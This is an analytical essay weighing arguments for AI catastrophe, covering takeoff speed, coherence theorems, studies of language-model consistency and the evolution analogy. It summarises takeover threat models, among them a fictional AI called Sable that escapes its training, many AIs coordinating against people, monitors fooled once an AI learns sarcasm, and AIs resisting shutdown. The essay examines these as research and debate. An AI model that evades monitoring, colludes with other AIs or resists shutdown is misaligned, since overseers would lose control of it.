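At a conference in 2019, Ngo counted at least six arguments for working on AI safety that were distinct in the sense that someone could accept any one of them and reject all the others. He thought this variety was weak evidence against the quality of the arguments. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may have settled on the conclusion first.

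He also gave a kinder interpretation, which he credits to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people could have feared that a government would use them deliberately, or that they would go off by accident, start a much larger chain reaction than expected, or destabilize politics. Their reasons would have differed, and at least one turned out to be wrong, but the worry was justified. But the comparison uses a danger that proved real, and people have also found many reasons for fears that came to nothing.

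*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay replying to the philosopher William MacAskill, takes the kinder view further. MacAskill had said that Christiano's gradual scenarios shared little with Bostrom's except the conclusion. According to the essay, people have only become less confident of a sudden jump. Christiano accepts the old argument that an AI better than humans at everything, including AI research, would improve very fast. In an interview, he described rough agreement among safety researchers that progress will probably have exploded by the time AI reaches human level. They disagree mainly about what happens before then.

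This is a fair account of what people believe about the pace of AI progress, but it is less convincing about the danger. The old argument was that a sudden jump in capability would leave no chance to practice on weaker systems, and gradual progress provides that chance.

One way to tell the two interpretations apart is to check whether people became less confident when they gave up a premise. Christiano and Grace reached a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's, as we would expect of people who had followed the argument. MIRI remained nearly certain. It says the jump was never necessary, which we can only judge by examining the argument.

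The core risk thesis also has fewer independent supports than Ngo's list of six arguments suggests. His last three arguments are that no human or group is safe with absolute power, that people could misuse AI or make disastrous mistakes with it, and that anything as important as AGI deserves attention. These would hold even if every AI had the goals its makers intended. The other three are the classic argument, the difficulty of getting a chosen goal into an AI, and Christiano's gradual scenario. All three assume that developers will not manage to give a very capable AI the right goals, so they would all fail if that turned out to be easy. The thesis therefore has one main premise, about goals, and two accounts of how people could lose control, one sudden and one gradual. The gradual account could still be right if the sudden one were wrong.

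### Collier and Harms on the need for a jump

The sharpest exchange on this question followed the September 2025 publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares. In her review, Collier complained that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and no defence, although the authors' near-certainty depends on it. The book says that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence, and that difficult engineering rarely works the first time. Collier thinks this makes sense only if today's AIs are so different from the superintelligence that studying them is useless. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she argues, people get more than one shot. The version of the review that Harms answered went further, calling the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows".

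Harms replied by checking the book's premises, as summarized by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. The first four are that superintelligence is possible and will come, that nobody understands AI minds well enough to give them reliable human values, that an AI trained to be generally capable will develop goals of its own, and that power is useful for nearly any goal. Harms found that none of these requires a jump. He allowed that if progress is slow, people might learn to align AI before it becomes dangerous. He also pointed out that the AI in the book's fictional takeover can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. The authors wrote it that way to show that their argument works without an intelligence explosion.

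The fifth point is that people get only one chance. Harms compared the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Everything people know about spacecraft is relevant, but they still get only one attempt, because a failure kills everyone. He thought the same applied to AI, however gradually it develops. Experience with weaker systems is valuable, but those systems pose an easier problem. People can learn something from an AI that tries to take over the world and fails, but that doesn't give them practice with one that would succeed.

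Harms also denied that the argument needs a single dominant AI, and quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right moment to act together. That scenario doesn't require one project to get far ahead, but it adds the assumption that the AIs would side with each other rather than with people. Collier later raised a similar doubt, asking why the copies of the AI in the book's story should all share the same goals throughout the takeover.

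In the comments, Collier agreed that she had been careless about the difference between an intelligence explosion and other kinds of jump, and that her strongest wording was inaccurate. She still held that the book needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. In the book's story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think overnight, and it works out how to improve itself, get around its training and escape. Collier objected that either Sable's abilities are new, in which case the story contains a jump, or they are only stronger versions of what current models do, in which case it is unclear why lessons from current models wouldn't help to contain it.

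One commenter replied that a sudden improvement does defeat the monitoring in the story, but that a small change could do the same. An overseer with no sense of humour might successfully monitor an AI that always means what it says, then misread its thoughts once it learns sarcasm. This is a plausible way for a safeguard to fail without a sudden improvement, but it doesn't show that every safeguard would fail.

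Collier then narrowed her objection to the claim that doom is certain. She would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. The book's case may be plausible without a jump, she wrote, but "I just can't see the argument that it's certain". Harms agreed that the book does not show that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and said he would be surprised if a reader came away from it as confident as Yudkowsky. He had already written that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

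By then Collier and Harms disagreed mostly about whether a misaligned superintelligence could take over the world at all. Collier thinks there is a wide range of ability at which an AI would be better than human experts but unable to defeat humanity, and that much depends on how people and other AIs respond. Biologists had told her that the kind of engineering in takeover stories would require many slow experiments. Harms takes the book's definition of superintelligence to include the ability to take over. That makes his point about having a single chance true by definition, but it leaves open when such an AI would arrive and how much people would know by then.

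Matthew Barnett, another commenter, went further than Collier and denied that there would be any critical moment. He expects AIs to take over more and more of the economy and government in successive releases, with developers correcting the faults of each in the next. He compared this to genetic engineering making each generation a little more capable, until modified people are in charge without anyone ever having built "the superhuman". Others replied that the point of no return may come long before anyone notices it. One observed that much of the stock market now depends on AI investment, unlike five years earlier, and that this already makes stopping more expensive.

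In a passage quoted in the same comments, Christiano says Yudkowsky often conflates two claims, and separating them helps settle who is right. Christiano accepts the first, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would make them lose control. He rejects the second, that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

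Harms is right about the first claim. If an AI that could take over is ever built, there will be a first one, even if progress toward it is gradual. This and the difficulty of instilling goals are enough to support the moderate thesis, which Collier also accepts.

Collier is right about the extreme thesis. Harms thinks earlier work has some use but won't be enough, and he believes Yudkowsky would agree. But whether it is enough depends on how much time people have and how closely the AIs they study resemble the dangerous one. A gradual takeoff improves both. MIRI predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods, but after a gradual takeoff the people who build it might understand a good deal more. Anyone who still stays above 90% has to be almost sure that all this practice would fail. There might be good reasons to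 think so, such as that competing companies won't use what they learn, but the premises Harms checked don't provide them.

### How much of the risk depends on the jump

A small calculation shows how differently two people can respond to the loss of the same premise. Let s be the probability of a sudden takeoff, a the probability of catastrophe if one happens, and b the probability of catastrophe if none does. The total risk is then

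s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose someone gives sudden takeoff a probability of 0.7, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.8 with it and 0.3 without it. Their overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If sudden takeoff is then ruled out, the estimate falls to 0.30. Someone else also gives sudden takeoff 0.7 but thinks it makes little difference, and puts catastrophe at 0.6 with it and 0.55 without it. Their estimate falls only from 0.585 to 0.55. In general, the estimate falls by the probability of sudden takeoff multiplied by the difference between the probabilities of catastrophe with and without it, so a premise can be very probable and still have little effect on the conclusion.

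The first two rows of the table are these cases, and the others apply the same formula to further invented numbers.

| Sudden takeoff (s) | Catastrophe with it (a) | Catastrophe without it (b) | Total risk | Risk once sudden takeoff is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
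| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The third and fourth rows reach 90% in different ways. In the third, sudden takeoff is far from certain, so the risk without it must also be high. Even if a sudden takeoff would certainly be fatal, b has to be at least two thirds to reach 90%. In the fourth, nearly all of the risk comes from sudden takeoff, so ruling it out removes two thirds of the estimate. In both cases, someone who rules out sudden takeoff has to give up the extreme thesis but should still accept the moderate one. Only a person whose b is already 0.9 or more can keep the extreme thesis, and Collier finds no argument for a b that high.

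The last row covers people who never thought a jump likely. One reader who responded to Adamczewski had the impression that many people moved by the argument from a jump thought a jump less than 50% likely but wanted to prepare for it anyway. Years of gradual progress are mostly what such people expected.

### Whether the takeoff premise has failed

Yudkowsky expected the jump in AI capabilities to begin only when an AI became good enough at AI research to improve itself, and AI has only recently started to do a noticeable share of that research. The gradual progress of the past decade is therefore weaker evidence against his prediction than it might seem.

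The prediction also conflates discontinuous progress with fast progress, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates. Progress is discontinuous if it switches abruptly to a faster kind of growth, but continuous progress can also be very fast. Christiano, for example, expects that before AI powerful enough to double the world economy in a year, there will be AI that makes it grow by half, probably years earlier. The argument about danger depends less on whether progress is continuous than on whether people have time to learn. Harms points to *AI 2027*, a scenario whose forecasters extended existing trends and still arrived at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. MacAskill, who considers large sudden leaps unlikely, thinks AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence within months or years; a few months would leave little room for trial and error.

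The essay compares AI with earlier technologies to see what could cause a real discontinuity. Guns started out worse than crossbows and improved gradually over centuries. Aircraft came abruptly, in large part because few people were working on them, which is not true of AI. Nuclear weapons came abruptly because a chain reaction doesn't start until everything is in place. For AI to advance discontinuously, it would have to be like nuclear weapons, with a threshold below which an AI trying to improve its successors soon stops finding improvements, and above which each improvement leads to the next.

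The two views therefore differ about the present. If there is a threshold, AI should speed up AI research very little until someone crosses it. Otherwise, AI should already be speeding it up somewhat, and by more each year.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published the most figures. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic had its own models rate the work, which people still supervised. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company also tested how well Claude picks the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

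AI can lead more of the research without making it go faster. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A company is not well placed to measure its own speedup. METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR warns that surveys of this kind rarely produce well-calibrated answers, and criticizes Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it.

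In October 2026, around the time of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment. Then in late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

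These two statements can both be true. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much looser idea than a program rewriting itself. AI could be contributing a great deal while progress stays on trend, for instance if each advance is harder to find than the last.

Simple arithmetic also suggests that the speed-up should be small at this stage. Suppose a research project is a series of tasks, and AI does 26% of them instantly. The rest still takes 74% of the original time, so the project goes about 1.35 times as fast. If AI does 12%, roughly the share of Google's code changes that needed no human, the project goes about 1.14 times as fast, which would be hard to notice in an index of capabilities. At 50% the project goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. Real research is messier,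 because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead and experiments still have to wait for chips. But on this arithmetic, a steady rise in automation could have modest effects for years and very large ones near the end, without any threshold.

The evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against a threshold, because Anthropic reports a moderate speed-up from AI that still needs supervision, but it does not count against a fast takeoff. Google's result is equally consistent with a fast takeoff that has not yet begun and with one that will never come. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. The Decoder describes a company scenario in which AI improves itself and only computing power limits the pace. Anthropic says that whether alignment can be solved in that case is "something we are least certain about". It fears that rare faults would build up from one generation to the next until people lost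 control.

A critic can reasonably lower the probability of sudden takeoff, mainly because the versions measured in hours or weeks look less likely than they did in 2008. But the critic can't treat it as refuted and discard every claim that depended on it. If the two people in the calculation each lowered that probability from 0.7 to 0.4, the first person's overall estimate of the risk would fall from 0.65 to 0.50, and the second's from 0.585 to 0.57.

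## Whether reasoning from idealized agents is an unreliable method

The case for danger might not need any of the failed route claims and still deserve less trust, if the theorists arrived at both in the same unreliable way. Much of their thinking was about idealized agents, the perfectly consistent decision-makers of the classic argument. A critic can turn this into an argument:

1. The theorists reached their conclusions about AI by reasoning from idealized agents.
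2. This method led them to false claims about the route to AGI.
3. A method that has led people to false conclusions deserves less trust the next time they use it.
4. Therefore the theorists' other conclusions from this method, including those about danger, deserve less trust.

The argument fails at step 2, because the main reasons Yudkowsky gave for his forecast of the path to AGI were comparisons with biology. But reasoning from idealized agents has its own faults. A critic can also make the same argument against the comparisons with biology, and part of the case for danger still depends on one of them.

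### What the theorem proves

An agent finds the expected utility of an option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-four chance of something worth 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 25, so the agent would rather have something worth 30 for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents this as a standard for rational preferences, not a description of how people or machines choose.

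In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit this pattern. They considered lotteries, which give each of several outcomes some probability. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out their four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
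- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then for any lottery Z and any probability p between 0 and 1, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
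- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The continuity axiom makes it possible to find these numbers. If we give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then an outcome in between has a utility of 0.7 when the agent is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

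The theorem is not about AI, and it does not imply that any real agent satisfies the axioms. The theorists needed another argument to show that any do.

### The money pump

The usual argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will let others exploit it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a professor in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000. The professor would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more, and slips the dean $20 to change the contract. There is also an associate professorship at $5,500. The professor prefers it to the assistant professorship, since the higher rank is worth losing $500, and pays another $20. For the same reason, the professor prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and pays $20 again. The professor now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and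 the dean can repeat the same trades.

Yudkowsky made this kind of reasoning a foundation of his case. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which he wrote for the explanatory website Arbital, begins by asking why an AI would care about a formula that happens to be popular with academics. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* answers with the example of an agent that trades pizza slices in a circle and ends up with its original slice and a penny less. The article suggests it might be provable more generally that an agent must be doing worse than it could by its own standards if no consistent ranking fits its choices.

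The coherence argument applies this to AI. The argument is that developers, or the AI itself, will remove any inconsistency they find that makes the AI less effective. By the time an AI is far more intelligent than people, it will have no inconsistencies left that people could predict, so to us it will look like an idealized agent. People who make the argument usually add that such an agent will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

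Thornley objects that nobody has proved the theorem this requires. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. Other theorems people cite either concern only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps do concern exploitation, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent will behave, one of which Thornley doubts.

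Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither to the other, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. An indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar, so this person has a gap in their preferences, which violates completeness. In principle, a trader could exploit the gap by getting them to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg minus a dollar. But the owner can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that an agent never has to act against its preferences to follow this rule if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead. Such an agent is immune to money pumps of this kind, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

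This could matter for safety, because an AI with a preferential gap between continuing to run and being switched off might not make even a small sacrifice to influence which happens.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Even a proof that advanced AI must maximize expected utility would be less informative than it seems, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Shah, an AI safety researcher, was not the first to notice this, but his essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* made it central to the debate.

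A robot that lies on the floor and twitches achieves the highest possible utility if its utility function assigns 1 to the complete history of the universe in which it twitches exactly as it did, and 0 to every other history. A function built the same way would give this result for anything else the robot might have done. Shah's own version works one action at a time, which also covers worlds with chance events. The robot gets 1 point whenever it does what it was going to do given everything that had happened so far, and 0 otherwise. After a hundred actions it has 100 points, and a robot that departed from the pattern even once would have fewer.

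The robot is therefore a perfect maximizer of expected utility, and it has no reason to gather resources or stop anyone from switching it off. So we can't conclude that an AI is dangerous just because it maximizes expected utility, unless we also assume something about its utility function. Shah rejected only the claim that intelligence by itself makes an agent pursue goals. He treated whether people are likely to build AI that pursues goals as a separate question.

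In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo looks for a definition of consistent behaviour that avoids Shah's problem. He imagines an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If the agent cares about whole histories, it may enjoy round trips, so spending $150 doesn't show that it is inconsistent. If it cares only about the state of the world at each moment, the trip looks like a waste, provided it could have stayed in San Francisco.

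The second definition is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but it excludes some sensible goals. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to tell whether they succeeded. Also, a traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since they are older and remember the trip. We ignore such differences, but no theorem implies that an AI must. Ngo concluded that it would be better to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement, than to use formal coherence to predict behaviour. He later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the general point.

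Researchers studying superintelligence had usually imagined a single rational agent with a utility function, an abstraction first developed as an idealized model of human decision-makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned this starting point and proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services instead. A service can be very good at its task and still stop when it has used its allotted time and resources. Much commercial AI fits this description, but companies are also training AI to work on increasingly long tasks on its own, which brings it closer to the agents Drexler thought unnecessary.

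### Three replies

The robot's utility function is very complicated. If the robot receives just twenty yes-or-no signals, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences, and the function may need a separate entry for each. "The more paperclips the better" takes only five words and lets us predict what an AI will do in situations nobody has seen before. The claim that advanced AI will behave as if it maximized a simple function of outcomes is therefore substantive. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity is a natural candidate for that connection, but the axioms don't imply it, so a defender of the claim needs some other reason to expect simple goals about outcomes.

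Katja Grace gives a more practical reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She thinks Shah's argument shows only that consistency rules out no behaviour, and that what matters is which behaviour it makes more likely. She also distinguishes between seeming consistent and being consistent. In her example, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 a week by agreeing that the owner will go only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes they can't attend. Some strange utility function fits all these choices, but if the assistant only wants good memberships and low prices, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards. It therefore has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. Grace expects the result to be a less wasteful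 version of the same assistant, and hardly ever something like the twitching robot.

Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent, and many still violate the independence axiom in well-known choices between gambles. She concludes from the coherence argument that advanced AI is at least slightly more likely to pursue goals, a much weaker claim than the argument's supporters used to make.

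Training may be a stronger pressure. *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes. Some change one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Replicators that waste effort like this should leave fewer descendants. Similarly, when developers reward an AI for results, strategies that waste effort this way score badly. This is the best of the replies because it also explains why an AI would care about outcomes at all. But training only removes inconsistencies that lower the AI's score, so it could produce an AI that pursues the goal of a programming task very consistently and has no stable views about anything else.

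Defenders can also treat the idealized agent as a limit that real systems approach. Physicists can rely on calculations with frictionless surfaces because they know what the simplification leaves out and how to correct for it. With AI, we don't know how far a system is from the ideal or whether it gets closer as it becomes more capable, though researchers have recently begun to measure both.

### Whether language models are becoming more consistent

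In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues found some support for the idealized picture. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the world, then checked the choices for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. Among the models tested, the rate fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest. Larger models were also more decisive, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately.

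A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without showing much about what a model values, so *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders". Each ladder is a series of versions of one statement, and each step should be more attractive than the last, as $100 is more attractive than $10. They compared every step with the same 30 other statements. A model with consistent values should choose higher steps more often.

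The models were often inconsistent. On the study's measure of coherence, the smallest of three related models scored 58.2% when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the middle-sized model scored 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning therefore seemed to matter more than size.

The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because a model can rank a given set of outcomes with almost no cycles and still fail to rank a better version of an outcome higher. Some of these failures may also be gaps like Thornley's rather than confusion, since a small improvement needn't settle a choice between very different things. But predicting how a superintelligence will act in circumstances nobody has encountered depends on its values extending consistently to new cases, and the evidence for that is weak.

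Asking a model what it prefers says little about how it acts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do when they fail. If a model steadily pursues a wrong goal, it should make the same mistake each time. If it is, in their phrase, a "hot mess", its mistakes should vary. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 0, and a model answers 1 half of the time and 5 the other half. The average is 3, so the squared bias is 9. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 13, and variance makes up 4/13 of it, or about 31%. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake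 and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The researchers gave models at least 30 attempts at each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on tasks that included science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. When the researchers split the attempts at a single question into shorter and longer ones, the longer ones were considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

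Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that takes steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

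Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes further than their results. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model's answers vary less and its consistent mistakes get smaller. For example, if squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the share rises from 50% to 67%. A wrong answer to a science question also rarely results from a wrong goal, however often the model repeats it. The researchers could measure bias only where they knew the right answer, which leaves out most of the situations people worry about.

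They do suggest a reason to expect incoherence to persist. Almost none of the possible systems that produce text or actions step by step act as optimizers of a fixed goal, so developers would have to work hard to get one. This argument is weak, because almost none of those systems write good English either, and training reliably produces ones that do. Their better argument is that small random errors add up over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging many attempts corrects them on an exam, and in their tests variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged. In the real world, an AI often can't undo an action and try again. Still, developers have a strong incentive to find other ways of correcting errors, because customers want AI that can finish long tasks. Letting models reason for longer already reduced incoherence slightly in all but one of the models tested,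 which is consistent with the benefit of reasoning in *Incoherent Values?*.

These studies show that the idealized agent poorly describes language models from 2025 and 2026, but not whether it will describe their successors. This poor fit weakens any prediction that depends on an AI having exactly consistent preferences. But the core risk thesis may not need that much consistency. Humans violate the axioms, change their minds and quarrel, yet they still took over the planet from less capable animals.

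### Where the 2008 forecast came from

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel lists the four main reasons for the basement scenario that he found in the debate with Hanson, and none of them is about consistent preferences. The scenario would be a good example for the critic's argument only if reasoning from idealized agents had produced it. The last column of the table shows what each reason fails to settle.

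| Observation | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte | The design of a mind can be short | How much computing and learning the design requires |
| The brain doesn't look very complicated next to a computer operating system | A few people could work out how it operates | Whether they would find the principles before others succeed by trial and error |
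| Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees | A small change in design can make an enormous difference | Whether the design mattered or just the size of the brain |
| Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced the human mind | Building a mind need not take a complicated method | How many attempts it takes |

The genome shows what went wrong, because its size limits the length of the instructions for building a brain but not the computation needed to carry them out. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each takes two bits to store because there are four possibilities, so the total is about 775 megabytes. The plan for a brain must fit into that, with room for the rest of the body, but a child still has to learn for years afterwards. A short program that needs tens of thousands of chips and a large part of the internet is as consistent with the genome's size as one that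 runs on a desktop computer.

The same goes for the other three. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the gap in ability between the species could be an argument for building bigger networks. Natural selection resembles modern training more than it resembles the work of a few programmers with deep insights, because both are simple procedures repeated an enormous number of times. Yudkowsky's observations were mostly sound, but he could not infer from them which route AI would take. Nor could they support his suggestion that the economy might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week.

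Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was also influenced by the state of AI in 2008, when it looked more like ordinary programming than it does now, and so expected progress to come from writing better code. Extrapolating from the methods of the day is an ordinary forecasting error, and it has nothing to do with reasoning from idealized agents either.

The timing also counts against the critic's argument. Coherence arguments do go back to about the time of the debate. Thornley traces the claim that exploitation forces agents to maximize expected utility to Steve Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI. But according to Garfinkel, some arguments for AI risk began to rely heavily on this claim only in the mid-2010s.

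There may still be an indirect connection. Someone who thinks of intelligence as an approximation to a short, elegant ideal would naturally expect a few brilliant insights to be enough to build it. Yudkowsky's guess of about ten more insights fits that way of thinking, but this is speculation about his motives, and the reasons he gave would have led to the same forecast anyway. Criticism of reasoning from idealized agents should rest on the method's own record, which is an overstated theorem and mixed evidence from language models, rather than on the forecast that AGI could be built in a basement.

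### Evolution and training

The critic can instead argue that the unreliable method is comparison with biology, rather than reasoning from idealized agents. This argument is better because its second step is true. It is also a problem for the theorists, whose main argument that developers can't instill goals is MIRI's comparison between training and human evolution.

How much the earlier failures should count against the method depends on how many there were. Suppose we give a method a 60% chance of being reliable, and that reliable methods are wrong 20% of the time and unreliable ones 60% of the time. Its first conclusion then has a 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% chance of being right. If that conclusion is wrong, the chance that the method is reliable falls to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.24), or one in three, and the chance that its next conclusion is right falls to 53%. After four independent failures,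 these chances would be about 2% and 41%.

The four route claims in this report's first table are closer to one failure than to four. The claims about architecture, computing power and project size all follow from the idea that a few insights would be enough, and the claim about a sudden jump depends partly on it too. With these invented numbers, roughly one failure is a reason for some extra doubt about the comparison with evolution, but not for ignoring it.

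It also matters whether the theorists use a comparison to show that something is possible or to predict what will happen. The human brain proves that a machine of its size can be intelligent, and this was never in doubt. Yudkowsky went wrong when he used facts about the brain to predict how people would build such a machine. Evolution likewise proves that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. But MIRI's argument also requires this to happen in training, to almost every very capable AI, and to a disastrous degree.

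There are several reasons why training might go better than evolution did:

- Evolution could select only genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, whereas training adjusts the connections in the network directly.
- Developers can test a network, change what they reward and start again, while evolution had no purpose and nobody to check the results.
- Our ancestors had never heard of genes, but a language model has read an immense amount about what people want.

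The last of these is less reassuring than it sounds, because understanding a goal doesn't make anyone adopt it. People now know what evolution selected them for and still use contraception. Testing also has limits, because developers can't test an AI in circumstances that don't exist yet. Evolution similarly shaped our tastes before junk food existed.

Hägele and colleagues divide the problem in a way that doesn't rely on evolution. A model's bias can come from a gap between its behaviour and its training objective, or from a gap between that objective and what its developers meant. The first gap corresponds roughly to the problem MIRI considers more fundamental. Hägele and colleagues worry more about the second. They expect it to dominate where the objective is badly specified, because the other errors shrink as models become more capable.

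Their experiments give this view some support, since larger networks came closer to the training objective. But they tested those networks on the same kind of problem used in training. The comparison with evolution is about what happens when circumstances change, so these results don't refute it.

Many discussions of misalignment use the language of idealized agents. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that people typically describe it as a mismatch between the utility function an AI has learned and the one its makers intended. If language models don't have utility functions, that description is wrong, but their goals could still differ from what their makers intended. People have no exact utility function either, yet what they want has drifted far from what evolution selected for.

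The comparison with evolution is therefore still useful as a warning, and it doesn't depend on the theorem or the money pump. It is enough to make the moderate thesis plausible, because it describes a real case of the failure people fear. But it is a single case, and evolution differs from training in ways that could matter a great deal. Nobody can derive a failure rate from it, let alone one high enough to support MIRI's estimate.

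## Whether the theory responds to evidence from today's AI

A theory that survives the failure of its early assumptions still deserves little trust if its supporters would have reached the same conclusion whatever happened. Some critics think this has become true of AI risk theory because it belongs to an old paradigm, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's word for the assumptions, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. But the theorists did foresee several kinds of misbehaviour that researchers have since found in AI, although imitation of human writing explains some of it equally well. The critics have a stronger case against MIRI's near-certainty, which good news about current AI has hardly changed.

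### A new technology and an old conclusion

In her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", because they use facts about current AI when these support it and fall back on pure reasoning when they don't. The book is about neural networks, not the hand-coded AIs Yudkowsky described in 2008, yet its conclusions are the same as his were then. One of Collier's examples is the chapter on why an AI would not keep people alive, where Yudkowsky and Soares answer five objections, including that people might make good trading partners or pets. She finds some of the answers convincing, but says people were already giving all of them in 2008.

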